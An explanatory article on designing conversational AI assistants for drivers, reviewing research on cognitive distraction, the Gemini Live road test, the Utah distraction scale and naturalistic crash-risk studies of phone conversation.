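# How a conversational assistant should behave when its user is driving

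## Drivers, attention and talking assistants

A conversational assistant is software that answers spoken questions and carries out spoken requests. Many now run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Drivers use them through a phone, Apple's CarPlay, Google's Android Auto or the car's own system. A driver can talk to an assistant with both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road, but the conversation still takes some of the driver's attention, and the assistant's developers have to decide what it should do about that distraction.

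Take a driver on a motorway at 100 km/h who says: "My blood test came back and my HbA1c is 6.8. What does that mean?" HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and 6.8 percent falls in the range that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, usually after a second test. The car covers about 28 metres every second, so an answer that takes half a minute to speak lasts more than 800 metres. The assistant could:

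- explain everything, as it would to someone at a desk: what the test measures, the thresholds, the likely causes, the treatments
- give the main point in a sentence or two and offer the rest for later
- ask whether the driver wants to hear this now or after parking
- postpone the subject and save an explanation on the phone
- decline to discuss medical results with a driver at all
- skip the explanation and offer to call the doctor's office
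- put the text on the car's screen

Each of these responses has a drawback. The full explanation occupies the driver longest. A refusal may lead the driver to look the number up on the phone, which also takes their eyes off the road and a hand off the wheel. Someone waiting on a blood test will hear "let's talk about this when you've parked" as a sign of bad news.

### Three kinds of distraction

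In voluntary guidelines for carmakers, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2013), sorted distraction into three kinds. Visual distraction makes the driver look away from the road, manual distraction takes a hand off the wheel, and cognitive distraction draws mental attention away from driving. One task can involve all three, as typing an address into a navigation screen does. Asking about a blood test by voice is mostly a cognitive distraction, but seldom only that. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, a road test of Google's spoken assistant Gemini Live by Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), drivers had to tap the car's screen twice before they could start talking.

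A secondary task is anything a driver does other than driving, including talking to an assistant. NHTSA's *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction* defines the term more narrowly, to cover only interactions with devices in the vehicle, but it includes navigation, so even a useful question about the route is a secondary task. Under the same definitions, a person in an automatic car is driving whenever the engine or motor is on and the transmission is out of Park, including while waiting at a red light.

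NHTSA warned that doing a mildly distracting task often or for a long time may raise crash risk as much as doing a harder task less often. This warning applies to conversation more than to most things people do in a car, because a conversation about diabetes can last until the driver's exit, while changing the temperature takes a few seconds.

### Why speech competes less than a screen, and still competes

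Multiple resource theory is the usual explanation for why talking interferes with driving less than reading does. The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed it partly from work on voice controls in aircraft cockpits. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman had treated mental effort as one general pool that every task draws on. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, a 2008 retrospective, Wickens describes how the results of more than 50 studies pointed to several separate pools. The fewer pools two tasks share, the less they interfere with each other. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, as do words and spatial judgement. Taking in and thinking about information draws on a different pool from acting on it. Wickens later added a split within vision, between the sharp central vision used to read a sign and the wide peripheral vision that helps keep a car in its lane.

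Steering uses the eyes, spatial judgement and hands, while a spoken conversation uses hearing, language and the voice. On Wickens's account, talking should therefore combine with driving far better than reading a screen does. But Wickens is explicit that the separation between seeing and hearing applies only to perception, not to thinking. Once a driver has heard the word "diabetes" and starts to wonder whether the lab made a mistake, or what to tell the family, having heard the news rather than read it no longer helps.

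In *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference*, Horrey and Wickens gave each pair of demands a conflict value from 0 (the two combine perfectly) to 1 (nobody can do both at once). Two tasks that both need central vision get 0.8. Listening to speech while using central vision gets 0.4. Thinking in words while thinking about space gets 0.6, whether the words were heard or read. These values are expert judgements rather than measurements, so their order matters more than the exact numbers.

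The two researchers then compared the model with the performance of 25 drivers in a simulator, who read back phone numbers of 4, 7 or 10 digits as they drove. The digits appeared just below the horizon or on a display near the centre console, or came through the car's speakers. The spoken version needed no vision, yet the researchers rated its total demand at 6, against 3 and 4 for the two displays, probably because digits stay on a display but a listener has to remember them. A listener also has to remember a spoken explanation of a blood test, which is much longer than ten digits.

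In the simulator, the extra task slowed drivers' reactions to hazards, but they protected their lane keeping. The model explained 98 percent of the variation in how much reactions slowed, though from only three data points, and only 2 percent of the variation in lane keeping. So a driver can hold the lane well, and presumably feel in control, while reacting late to a car that pulls out.

Other experiments had similar results. In *The Effect of Distraction Modality on Driver Performance*, Louw, Zschernack and Gobel (2013) had 24 students drive while attending to a text. Driving got about 19 percent worse when the students heard the text, 31 percent worse when it appeared in the centre of their view and 54 percent worse when it appeared to the side. Yang's study of drivers' eye movements found that listening tasks overlapped less with driving than a visual task did, but that drivers' gaze narrowed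 while they listened, so they took in less of the road even though their eyes stayed on it.

How much this matters depends on the road. Cognitive load is the share of a driver's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. In Wickens's account, people whose tasks require less than their full capacity have some left for surprises, and their performance breaks down once the tasks require more than they have. The blood-test question might leave a driver with plenty of spare capacity on an empty motorway and none at a busy junction. Monk and colleagues, two of whom work for Google, found that talking to Gemini Live imposed about the same load as a hands-free phone call.

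### From commands to conversation

Voice control in cars dates from 1996, when Mercedes-Benz introduced Linguatronic, a voice-controlled system for the car phone. According to *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), most in-car systems still require the driver to memorise a set of commands, each of which triggers a particular function. The software sorts the driver's words into slots. In *MAC-SLU* (2025), a benchmark for speech understanding in cars, "Close the car window" becomes an intent (car control), an object (car window) and an action (close). Such a system is limited, with no slot for a term like HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar), but the limitation is also a safety feature of sorts, because the designers can list and test every function before the car goes on sale.

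Nobody can write that list for a language model, because the driver can raise any subject, follow up, correct a misunderstanding and change the subject again. In the Gemini Live test, a single question and answer took about 30 seconds, and the researchers expected the longer conversations to average about three minutes, in which a car at 100 km/h travels five kilometres.

These assistants can also carry out tasks by calling other software. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), a study from BMW and two German universities, gives the example of a driver who wants to visit a Mr. Bergheim, whose address is in an email, and to stop at a fast charger if the battery drops below 10 percent. The assistant finds the contact, picks a charger and starts the navigation. This can spare the driver a lot of tapping, but a distracted "yes" can have more serious consequences than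 it did when the request was to close a window.

A language model has no view of the road unless someone adds one. A question typed on a sofa and the same question spoken in the fast lane can reach it as the same words. Carmakers have started to experiment with giving assistants a view of the road. Volvo Cars announced a demonstration for May 2026 in which Gemini would use the cameras of its EX60 model, with the driver's permission. In July, *Google just showed off Gemini's next big leap for cars* (Sharma, 2026) reported that the feature was still experimental, that the EX60 appeared to be the only car to support it, and that Gemini would get access to the camera only after the driver invoked it. Volvo's examples are reading parking signs, making sense of lane markings and asking about landmarks or restaurants. They do not include judging whether it is a bad moment to talk, which would be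 hard to do with a camera that is available only after the driver has spoken.

### Who controls what

At least five parties shape what the driver hears.

- The model's developer trains the model, and with that sets its habits: how long it tends to talk, what it refuses, how readily it asks a question back.
- The app maker writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets before the user speaks, and chooses which tools it can call.
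- The car platform, the software layer such as CarPlay or Android Auto, decides what an app may do on the car's screen and speakers.
- The carmaker controls the vehicle's sensors, and can pass on the speed or the gear or keep them to itself.
- The user can ask for shorter answers, change the settings, or say "stop".

One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, makes both Gemini and Android Auto. In the EX60 demonstration, Google supplied the model, Volvo supplied the cameras, and the driver gave permission. Bond and colleagues describe Volkswagen's plan for ChatGPT, which put an automotive software company, Cerence, between the model's developer and the carmaker. When the driver uses a phone that isn't connected to the car, neither the platform nor the carmaker is involved. For that case, NHTSA has promoted a drive mode, a simplified interface that limits what the phone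 can do. NHTSA's *Drive-Mode Design Best Practices* (2026) sets out a plan to test existing drive modes with drivers.

The company that has the car's speed reading is often not the company that writes the assistant's instructions. A developer can train a model to be brief with drivers, but this has no effect if no one tells the model that its user is driving. In interviews, participants in the study by Kirmayr and colleagues wanted an assistant that adapts how much it says to the situation, and a simple way to override it when it gets this wrong.

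### What the death toll leaves out

Distraction-affected crashes killed 3,208 people in the United States in 2024, according to the latest official count, NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026). That is 8 percent of the 39,254 road deaths that year. In 437 of the 3,208 deaths, at least one driver in the crash was using a cellphone.

The count rests on police reports, which are an unreliable record of distraction. Some police forms have a field for it and others leave it to the officer's narrative, so some states may report too little and others too much. Often the only source is the surviving driver, who has good reason not to mention being distracted. If the driver died, there may be no source at all. NHTSA's coding scheme has entries for phone conversations, including hands-free ones, and for drivers "lost in thought", but none specifically for conversations with the car itself. An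 officer can find a half-written text message on a phone, but being lost in thought leaves no such evidence.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, measured part of the gap between drivers' phone use before crashes and what police reports record, in a study that Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, covered in August. According to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes*, researchers took crashes that safe-driving apps had detected on drivers' phones and matched them to police reports by time and place, which gave them nearly 17,000 crashes in four states between 2021 and 2024. *Undercounting of cellphone use in police crash reports* found that the apps had recorded phone use within 10 seconds of the crash in 4 percent of single-vehicle crashes and 5 percent of two-vehicle crashes. Police reports mentioned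 cellphone distraction in less than 1 percent. Phone use just before a crash does not prove that the phone caused it, but the police reports missed most of that use.

The same NHTSA note also cites a separate estimate based on a naturalistic driving study, which records ordinary people in their own driving. It puts deaths from crashes involving distraction at 10,546 in 2019, more than three times the police-based figure for 2024. Even this method probably misses a lot of cognitive distraction, since cameras show where drivers look and what their hands are doing far better than what they are thinking about. Roadside surveys have the same weakness. In NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024*, observers saw 1.9 percent of drivers holding a phone to the ear, 0.5 percent talking on a visible headset and 4.5 percent handling a device. None of these groups includes drivers who talk to an assistant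 through the dashboard with both hands on the wheel.

So nobody knows how many people die because a driver was deep in conversation with an assistant. The number could be small, since an undercount is no evidence that talking causes crashes. Whoever specifies an assistant has to choose its behaviour without that number, and the driver with the blood test raises four questions about it:

1. How long should a spoken answer be, and where should it pause?
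2. Should the assistant put off a hard topic, such as a possible diagnosis, until the driver has parked?
3. Which tasks take so much thought that it should decline them while the car is moving?
4. Should it hold back from persuading a driver, say to buy a glucose monitor, when the driver has little attention to spare for judging the offer?

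## How much attention a conversation takes from driving

Cameras can't record what a driver is thinking about, so researchers measure cognitive distraction by giving drivers a small extra task and seeing how much worse they do it while talking.

### How researchers measure load

The usual extra job is the detection response task (DRT), which has its own international standard, ISO 17488. When Monk and colleagues tested Gemini Live on the road, it worked like this:

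1. The driver wore a small vibrating device on the collarbone and a switch on the left middle finger.
2. The device buzzed every three to five seconds, at random intervals, so the driver couldn't anticipate the next buzz.
3. The driver pressed the switch on feeling the buzz.
4. A press between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the buzz began counted as a hit. Everything else was a miss: no press, a late press, or a press too early to be a reaction.
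5. The researchers worked out the miss rate (the share of buzzes that the driver missed) and the average response time.

Feeling a buzz takes neither eyes nor ears, so a miss mostly reflects a lack of spare attention. Other versions use a light instead. Miss rates and response times should be considered together, because a driver can react quickly to the buzzes they notice and still miss many others. Monk and colleagues, citing the standard, explain that researchers can't rank tasks by response time alone once drivers miss more than 20 percent of the signals.

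The detection response task (DRT) shows that a task takes up attention, but a given rate of missed buzzes doesn't translate into a given number of late stops. In tests for NHTSA, Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues found that mental load had a small effect on drivers' braking when the car ahead braked unexpectedly, and no effect when they expected it to brake (*Detection Response Task Evaluation for Driver Distraction Measurement for Auditory-Vocal Tasks*, 2019).

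Researchers measure visual distraction with eye trackers. They report the average length of a driver's glances away from the road and the total time the driver's eyes are off the road during a task. NHTSA's guidelines for screens limit the average glance to 2 seconds and the total to 12. An older guideline from carmakers allows a total of 20 seconds.

Researchers also ask drivers how hard the task felt. The most common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, has six questions on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. It's easy to use, but it records only the load that drivers notice.

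A miss rate of 43 percent is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers also test tasks of known difficulty for comparison. In an n-back task, a voice reads out numbers and the driver repeats the latest one (0-back), the one before it (1-back) or the one before that (2-back). Operation span (OSPAN) is harder. The driver hears a sum such as "3 / 1 – 1 = 2", answers true or false, and then hears a word such as "cat". After two to five of these rounds, the driver has to recall all the words in order. OSPAN is a useful upper reference point because drivers are unlikely to choose a task this demanding in traffic.

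### The Utah scale

David Strayer's group at the University of Utah turned such measurements into a scale that journalists and safety campaigners could use. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that American motoring clubs support, paid for the work. As Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III*, explain, driving with no other task defines category 1 and OSPAN defines category 5. The group placed everyday activities between the two, using results from a laboratory, a simulator and a car on residential streets:

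- Listening to the radio or an audiobook came out low.
- Talking to a passenger or on a phone, hand-held or hands-free, reached about category 2. So did listening to messages without replying.
- Dictating replies to messages reached category 3.
- Using Siri, Apple's assistant, to send texts, post on social media and manage a calendar in 2014 went above category 4.

The dictation system made no recognition errors, because an experimenter secretly typed in what the driver said. Drivers never had to look at it or correct it, yet composing a reply still took more attention than a phone call. Better speech recognition alone therefore won't reduce the load to that of listening. A nicer voice won't either, since the group found no systematic difference between messages in human and synthetic voices. With Siri, drivers had to deal with errors as well as compose messages. It responded differently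 to what seemed to be the same command, and after a failed dictation the driver had to start again. Two drivers crashed in the simulator while using it.

*Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), the largest study in the series, tested 257 drivers, aged 21 to 70, in ten car models from 2015. They drove a 2.7-mile loop in Salt Lake City, at no more than 25 mph, while they called contacts, dialled numbers and tuned the radio by voice. They then took the car home for five days to practise and came back for a second test. The average rating was 3.34, and the ten systems ranged from 2.37 to 4.57. All ten did much the same jobs, so much of that spread comes from design. Systems that drivers found intuitive, and that let them finish tasks quickly, had lower ratings.

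Practice helped a little, but systems that were hard on the first day were still hard after a week. Age mattered more: the oldest drivers' response times were 18 percent longer than the youngest drivers' when both groups were only driving, and 30 percent longer when both were using the voice system.

How alarming these numbers are depends on the threshold for danger. AAA (2015), the federation of motoring clubs, treated any rating of 2 or more as potentially dangerous. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (2015) gives a typical phone call 2.3, which puts an ordinary hands-free call above that threshold. Monk and colleagues, however, use the same kind of call as their example of an established low-risk activity. The disagreement is about whether the load leads to crashes, which load measurements alone can't show.

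### Up to 27 seconds afterwards

The Utah group also noticed that drivers did worse on the DRT between voice tasks than when they had no voice tasks at all. To see how long this lasted, they grouped the signals after each task into three-second periods and compared the average response time in each period with that for driving alone. Drivers were still measurably slower up to 27 seconds after finishing a task, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 750 metres.

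Most of the effect fades much sooner. The researchers' fitted curve falls from about 805 milliseconds in the first three seconds to about 530 by the ninth three-second period, and more than half of that drop comes within nine seconds. They estimated that load fell to category 4 on the scale after about 6 seconds, category 3 after 9 and category 2 after 15. For the last 12 of the 27 seconds, then, the load was roughly at or below that of a phone call.

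Strayer and colleagues think the delay comes from the effort of leaving one task and fully returning to another. Some of it may also come from anticipation, since the drivers knew they would get another instruction further along the route. The figure also comes from the rigid command systems of 2015. Monk and colleagues measured load during conversations with Gemini Live but not afterward, so nobody knows whether the effect of an easier conversation wears off faster, or whether worrying news, such as a diabetes diagnosis, takes longer to wear off because it is harder to put aside.

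### NHTSA's tests of voice control

In a study commissioned by NHTSA, *In-Vehicle Voice Control Interface Performance Evaluation*, Jenness, Boyle and colleagues (2016) had 64 drivers in Maryland and Seattle demonstrate, in their own cars, the voice systems they already used. The drivers often had trouble, frequently because the system misheard them, and they didn't necessarily blame the system. The researchers concluded that a test that used only error-free attempts would not represent what drivers experience.

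The researchers then deliberately varied the errors and delays. In a simulator study and a separate computer-based test, each with 48 people, participants used a simulated voice system to work a radio, a navigation system and a calendar. When the system misheard more often or took longer to respond, participants looked away more, but their response times on the detection response task (DRT) suggested less cognitive load.

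This is hard to reconcile with the Utah group's view that errors made Siri so demanding. Perhaps a person waiting for a slow system has nothing to say or work out, and so has attention to spare for the buzz, but looks at the screen to see what has gone wrong. The Utah group also compared whole systems that differed in many ways besides their error rates. Jenness and colleagues concluded that no single measure is enough to judge a voice system. On the DRT alone, a slow and error-prone assistant could look better than a good one.

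In a follow-up, *In-Vehicle Voice Control Interface Evaluation*, Jenness, Boyle and colleagues (2020) tested which measures work both in a simulator and on a real highway. The DRT distinguished voice tasks from plain driving, with similar results in both places. Voice tasks made no detectable difference to how well drivers matched the changing speed of the car ahead or how fast they tapped the brake when its brake lights came on, although these measures are closer to driving itself. But each of the two experiments had only nine drivers, so the researchers could easily have missed small effects.

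The follow-up also compared speech alone with speech plus a display. In one task, drivers had to find the best American restaurant among five, each described by cuisine, star rating, number of reviews, price and distance. Drivers finished sooner and made fewer mistakes when they had a display. With speech alone, they had to wait for the whole list and remember the candidates, and they rated the task as more demanding.

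Yet the spoken version looked far safer when the researchers estimated crash risk. They took recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, replaced the original drivers' glances with those of the people in the experiments, and simulated the outcomes. With glances from the second experiment, speech-only tasks led to essentially no crashes. But the simulation accounted only for where drivers looked, so it missed any effect of trying to remember which restaurant was cheaper while watching the road.

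### Gemini Live on public roads

All of these systems were older than today's assistants. The road test by Monk and colleagues, from January 2026, put Gemini Live through similar measurements. Drivers followed a route of about 72 minutes around Bowie, Maryland, in a 2025 Chevrolet Trailblazer, and did five tasks on the way:

- following directions on the screen, with the spoken directions off
- a hands-free call of about a minute and a half with an experimenter elsewhere
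- a single question to Gemini Live and its answer (single-turn)
- a conversation with Gemini Live of at least two rounds (multi-turn)
- OSPAN

The screen directions stayed on throughout, so the first task served as the baseline. The table gives the main results. It also includes a column, not calculated by the researchers, that shows where each miss rate falls on the scale from the baseline rate to the OSPAN rate.

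| Task | Miss rate | Distance from baseline to OSPAN | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen directions only | 0.287 | 0% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free call | 0.431 | 61% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s |
| Gemini Live, single-turn | 0.445 | 67% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini Live, multi-turn | 0.430 | 61% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s |
| OSPAN | 0.523 | 100% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s |

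For the multi-turn conversation, the calculation is (0.430 − 0.287) / (0.523 − 0.287), or about 61 percent. In a two-minute conversation with about 30 buzzes, a driver would miss roughly 13, compared with 9 with the screen directions alone.

The 61 percent figure is rough because each miss rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. It also depends on the baseline, which included a secondary task, following directions on a screen. Driving alone would probably have produced fewer misses, which would put the conversation closer to OSPAN. On the Utah scale, a phone call similar to the one in Maryland rates 2.3, about a third of the way from plain driving to OSPAN. The two positions aren't directly comparable, because the Utah scale combines several kinds of measurement.

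Monk and colleagues found no significant difference between Gemini Live and the phone call, but that doesn't prove they are equal. The researchers note that the DRT is good at telling easy tasks from very hard ones but poor at separating tasks in the middle. They also conclude that both kinds of Gemini conversation fall between the baseline and OSPAN, but although the multi-turn miss rate was significantly lower than OSPAN's, the single-turn rate was not.

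Load did not build up as conversations went on. The researchers found no trend over as many as 14 turns or six minutes. This matters for how long an assistant's answers should be, but a longer conversation still loads the driver for longer. At the same miss rate, a driver who talks for six minutes misses three times as many buzzes as one who talks for two.

Glances at the screen were short in every task, well under NHTSA's 2-second limit. Total looking time is harder to compare because the tasks differed so much in length. Drivers looked at the screen for 5.6 seconds of a single-turn exchange, or 16 percent of its roughly 35 seconds. They looked for about 8 percent of the multi-turn conversations, which averaged just over two minutes. The two taps that start Gemini Live, and the optional one that stops it, probably account for much of the looking in a short exchange. The single-turn task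 passed NHTSA's test, which requires at least 85 percent of drivers to look for less than 12 seconds in total, but the multi-turn task failed. Both passed the carmakers' 20-second limit.

The drivers reported little mental effort when talking to Gemini Live. Their median rating was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as for the phone call and for following the screen, compared with 4.5 for OSPAN. Monk and colleagues write that the ratings generally mirrored the objective measures, and for OSPAN they did. But two of the tasks rated 1 had miss rates of 29 and 43 percent. If an assistant had relied on these drivers to say when a task was too demanding, most of them would have said nothing.

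### How far the Gemini result reaches

Google employed two of the five authors and commissioned the test from Exponent, a consulting firm. It also helped to conceive the study and took part in the decision to submit it for publication. Exponent describes the software as a version of Gemini designed to encourage extended conversation. Google's involvement is a reason to put more weight on the measurements than on the conclusion that they support "safe deployment". It doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the paper reports results that are awkward for Google, such as the failed 12-second test.

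The researchers don't state how many drivers' data they analysed. They recruited 32 and excluded six, which leaves 26, but their target was 24, and they describe a group with three men and three women in each of four age bands, which also adds up to 24. Either way, the group is small, and nobody in it was over 60, although the Utah results suggest that talking to a car distracts older drivers more.

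Everyone in the group already used a voice assistant at least three times a week. People new to voice assistants may find it harder, and even some of these regular users talked over Gemini Live at first. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments on Modern Voice Commands Research* (2026) raises a similar concern that data from a planned NHTSA study would probably reflect relatively favourable conditions, because the drivers would use systems they already know.

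The route avoided highways, had a top speed limit of 45 mph and kept stop signs and traffic lights to a minimum. A car at that speed covers 20 metres a second, while the motorway driver with the blood test covers 28. Motorway driving is often less demanding from moment to moment, so the load of a conversation might be easier to handle there, but the car travels further during any delay in reacting.

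The researchers also removed some of the hardest moments. They could exclude a trial because of a technical fault, a driving mistake such as a missed turn, or unusually difficult traffic, and they replaced excluded trials with practice ones. This is a reasonable way to get clean data on a typical conversation, but distraction can cause a missed turn, and drivers have the least attention to spare in difficult traffic. When a learner driver stopped abruptly in front of the test car, the experimenter paused the conversation until the participant was ready to go on. Outside an experiment, the driver or the assistant would have to do that.

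For anyone writing a driving policy (the rules for how an assistant changes its behaviour when its user is driving), the study's most important limitation may be its choice of topics. Drivers chose their own topics or picked from suggested prompts, and nobody had to take in a possible diagnosis, argue about money or compare insurance policies. Monk and colleagues cite earlier research that found harder conversations can make people worse at detecting things at the edge of their vision. The 61 percent figure therefore describes casual chat, and the blood-test conversation could well be more demanding.

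The miss rates were also high. Drivers missed 29 percent of the buzzes even without a conversation, well above the 20 percent at which response times stop being reliable on their own. In practice, this leaves the miss rate as the only usable measure of cognitive load. The response times are consistent with it, at 0.89 seconds for the baseline, 0.99 for the multi-turn conversation and 1.03 for OSPAN.

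The test may overstate how much attention a conversation takes when a sensible driver chooses to start it. The drivers had to talk when the experimenter told them to, whereas in ordinary life they can wait for a red light or an empty stretch of road. This limitation applies less to a conversation that the assistant starts or prolongs with another question.

### What talking replaces

A driver who can't ask an assistant may well use a screen, so the distraction of talking has to be compared with that of tapping. *Hey! Pay Attention! Drivers Find Multitasking Tough When Using Touchscreens, Says Study* (Frank, 2026) reported that drivers who used a touchscreen weaved 41.9 percent more. The article covers *Touchscreens in Motion* (Shen, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute. In the experiment, 16 people drove through a simulated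 city while tapping circles on a tablet to their right. In some rounds they also did an n-back memory task.

The drivers' average distance from the centreline rose from 0.355 to 0.406 metres when they used the touchscreen, an increase of about 14 percent. The paper's summary gives a figure of 41.9 percent, but that is the increase in the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results were spread around the average and rose from 0.086 to 0.122 metres. The effect on steering is statistically significant, but it is about a third of the size that the summary suggests.

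The eye-tracking results are stronger evidence against using the screen. Drivers who were tapping the screen, with no n-back task, had their eyes on the road only 43 percent of the time. Each look away lasted 1.2 seconds on average, and 16 percent lasted more than 2 seconds. Drivers talking to Gemini Live looked at the screen for 0.6 to 0.7 seconds at a time. The gap is large, but the comparison is loose because the first group tapped continuously in a simulator with no other traffic, while the Gemini Live group drove on real roads. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) reports that in road tests of built-in systems in two 2013 cars, screens and buttons also drew longer and more frequent glances than voice did, but the drivers rated voice as more work.

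So voice is a good substitute when the driver would otherwise have done the same task by hand, such as entering an address. The driver asking about the blood test might otherwise have looked up the result on a phone, which would leave just as much to think about afterwards. But they might also have left the question until the evening, in which case all the attention the conversation takes is extra. How much attention an assistant saves depends on which of these the driver would have done, and none of the experiments measured that.

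Doing a demanding mental task while using a screen is probably the worst case. When Shen and colleagues added the 2-back task, drivers took 20 percent longer to hit each target on the screen. Their glances also shortened, to 0.9 seconds on average, because they had too little attention left for the screen. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean they drove more safely, since they were under more load and steered no better. An assistant that explains a blood-test result while the driver is choosing from a menu would put its user in a similar position. A sensible rule, though none of these researchers tested it, would be for the assistant to stay silent until the driver has finished with the screen, and never to require a tap in the middle of an answer.

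## Whether talking makes crashes more or less likely

In experiments, conversation slows drivers' reactions. A 2018 meta-analysis, cited by Monk and colleagues, found that drivers who were talking, on a phone or to a passenger, reacted moderately more slowly to hazards and missed more targets at the edge of their vision. But most studies that record ordinary people in their own cars for weeks or months find no rise in crash risk from hands-free talking, and a few find that the risk falls.

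The two results don't have to contradict each other. In an experiment, the researcher decides when the driver talks and then stages an event the driver must react to. On an ordinary trip, the driver chooses when to talk, and a slow reaction does no harm unless, say, the car ahead brakes at that moment. The recordings could also be missing a real effect. The explanation matters to designers because, if drivers protect themselves by choosing when to talk, an assistant that chooses for them takes that protection away.

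### How researchers estimate the risk

In a naturalistic driving study, software flags hard braking and swerves in the recordings, and trained staff watch the video to find the real crashes. They note what the driver was doing in the few seconds before each crash and during a sample of ordinary driving, called the baseline. If drivers were talking more often before crashes than in the baseline, talking may have added to the risk.

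The usual measure is the odds ratio. Fitch, Soccolich and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Hand-Held and Hands-Free Cell Phone Use on Driving Performance*, a study for NHTSA, collected 342 "safety-critical events" and 2,308 stretches of ordinary driving. Their events included near-crashes and milder conflicts as well as crashes. To estimate the risk of talking on a phone, they compared drivers who were talking with drivers who were doing nothing but driving:

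| | Talking on a phone | Only driving |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical events | 28 | 154 |
| Ordinary driving | 259 | 1,068 |

The odds ratio is (28 / 154) / (259 / 1,068), or 0.75, where 1 would mean no difference. Because such events are rare, this means roughly a 25 percent lower risk, but the estimate is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.49 to 1.15, so talking might have roughly halved the risk or raised it by 15 percent.

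### What the main studies found

Fitch and colleagues recorded 204 drivers for about a month each in 2011 and used their phone records to see when they were on a call. They recruited only people who said they talked on the phone while driving at least once a day, and these drivers spent 10.6 percent of their driving time on the phone. Handling a phone raised the odds of a safety-critical event by 73 percent. Talking did not raise the odds, whether the driver held the phone (odds ratio 0.79), used a headset or speakerphone (0.73) or used the car's built-in system (0.71). The figure for built-in systems, which are the closest to a modern car assistant, is based on only six events. Drivers also handled their phones during more than half of the hands-free calls the researchers sampled.

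Most of the later evidence comes from one much larger set of recordings. Between 2010 and 2013, the second US Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) recorded more than 3,000 drivers at six sites. Several teams have since analysed the recordings and got very different results.

*Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Victor, Dozza and colleagues, 2015) covered only cases where a driver hit or nearly hit the car ahead. It used data that were 20 to 30 percent complete and compared each event with a similar stretch of driving by the same person. Talking on a phone appeared to cut the risk to a tenth, and none of the drivers who crashed had been on a call.

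*Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) studied 905 crashes that caused injury or damage, excluding near-crashes, and found that talking on a hand-held phone roughly doubled the odds of a crash. For comparison, Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) says that driving well above the speed limit raises crash risk to about 13 times normal. IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* (2015) also reported significantly higher odds of a crash when talking on a phone, once the researchers had excluded incidents such as a tyre hitting a kerb.

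*Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) then compared 566 crashes with 1,749 stretches of ordinary driving. Each stretch came from the driver who crashed, within the three months before the crash, at a similar time of day and speed, and in similar weather and traffic. This time the estimate for hand-held talking was close to 1.

| Study | Type of talking | Events | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
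|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch and colleagues | phone calls of all kinds | 342 crashes, near-crashes and conflicts | 0.75 (0.49–1.15) |
| Victor and colleagues | phone calls | rear-end crashes and near-crashes | 0.1 (0.01–0.7) |
| Dingus and colleagues | hand-held calls | 905 crashes | 2.2 (1.6–3.1) |
| Owens and colleagues | hand-held calls | 566 crashes | 1.16 (0.50–2.70) |

Owens and colleagues couldn't calculate a ratio for hands-free calls. They found such calls in only 2 crashes and 25 baseline stretches, so one more crash would have raised any estimate by half.

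### Why the same recordings give different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Dingus and colleagues compared talkers with "model driving", in which the driver was alert, sober and doing nothing else, but many of their talkers were doing something besides talking. The analysis also didn't account for the possibility that people who phone while driving take more risks in general. Owens and colleagues removed that second problem by comparing each driver with themselves. They point to an earlier study in which the same change of method reduced the odds ratio for moderately complex tasks from 2.1 to 1.3. The doubling that Dingus and colleagues found is therefore probably due as much to differences in who phones while driving as to the effect of talking.

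Two studies, from 1997 and 2005, used phone records and concluded that a call roughly quadruples the risk of a crash, with or without a hands-free kit. They compared phone use just before the crash with phone use at an earlier time, such as the same time the day before. Fitch and colleagues describe a later criticism that people may have spent less of the earlier period driving, and so had fewer chances to make a call while driving. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to about 1, which would mean that a call doesn't change the risk.

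Two analyses did find added risk from mental distraction. Monk and colleagues list a 2019 study by Dingus's group among those that found no added risk from conversation, but its results were mixed. It looked at 3,454 SHRP 2 drivers and analyzed a group of mainly mental tasks, most often talking to a passenger. Together, these tasks did not raise the odds of a crash compared with all driving, but they did compared with model driving. Hands-free calls alone showed no increase. Talking may therefore be no riskier than drivers' usual behavior, but riskier than driving with full attention.

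In a master's thesis, *The Effects of Cognitive Executive Load on Driving Crashes and Near-Crashes*, Sullivan (2022) studied drivers who combined conversation with another task. Drivers who texted while talking or singing had significantly higher odds of a crash or near-crash than model drivers, as did those who dialled during a phone call. Adding conversation to reaching for an object or looking at something outside the car made little difference to the odds. Sullivan concludes that the mental load of the combination causes the increased risk.

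The effect appeared in drivers aged 16 to 29 but not in those aged 30 to 64, and there were too few cases to test older drivers. The numbers were small throughout. The study did not find texting alone significantly risky, although other studies have. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about talking to a young driver who is busy with something else.

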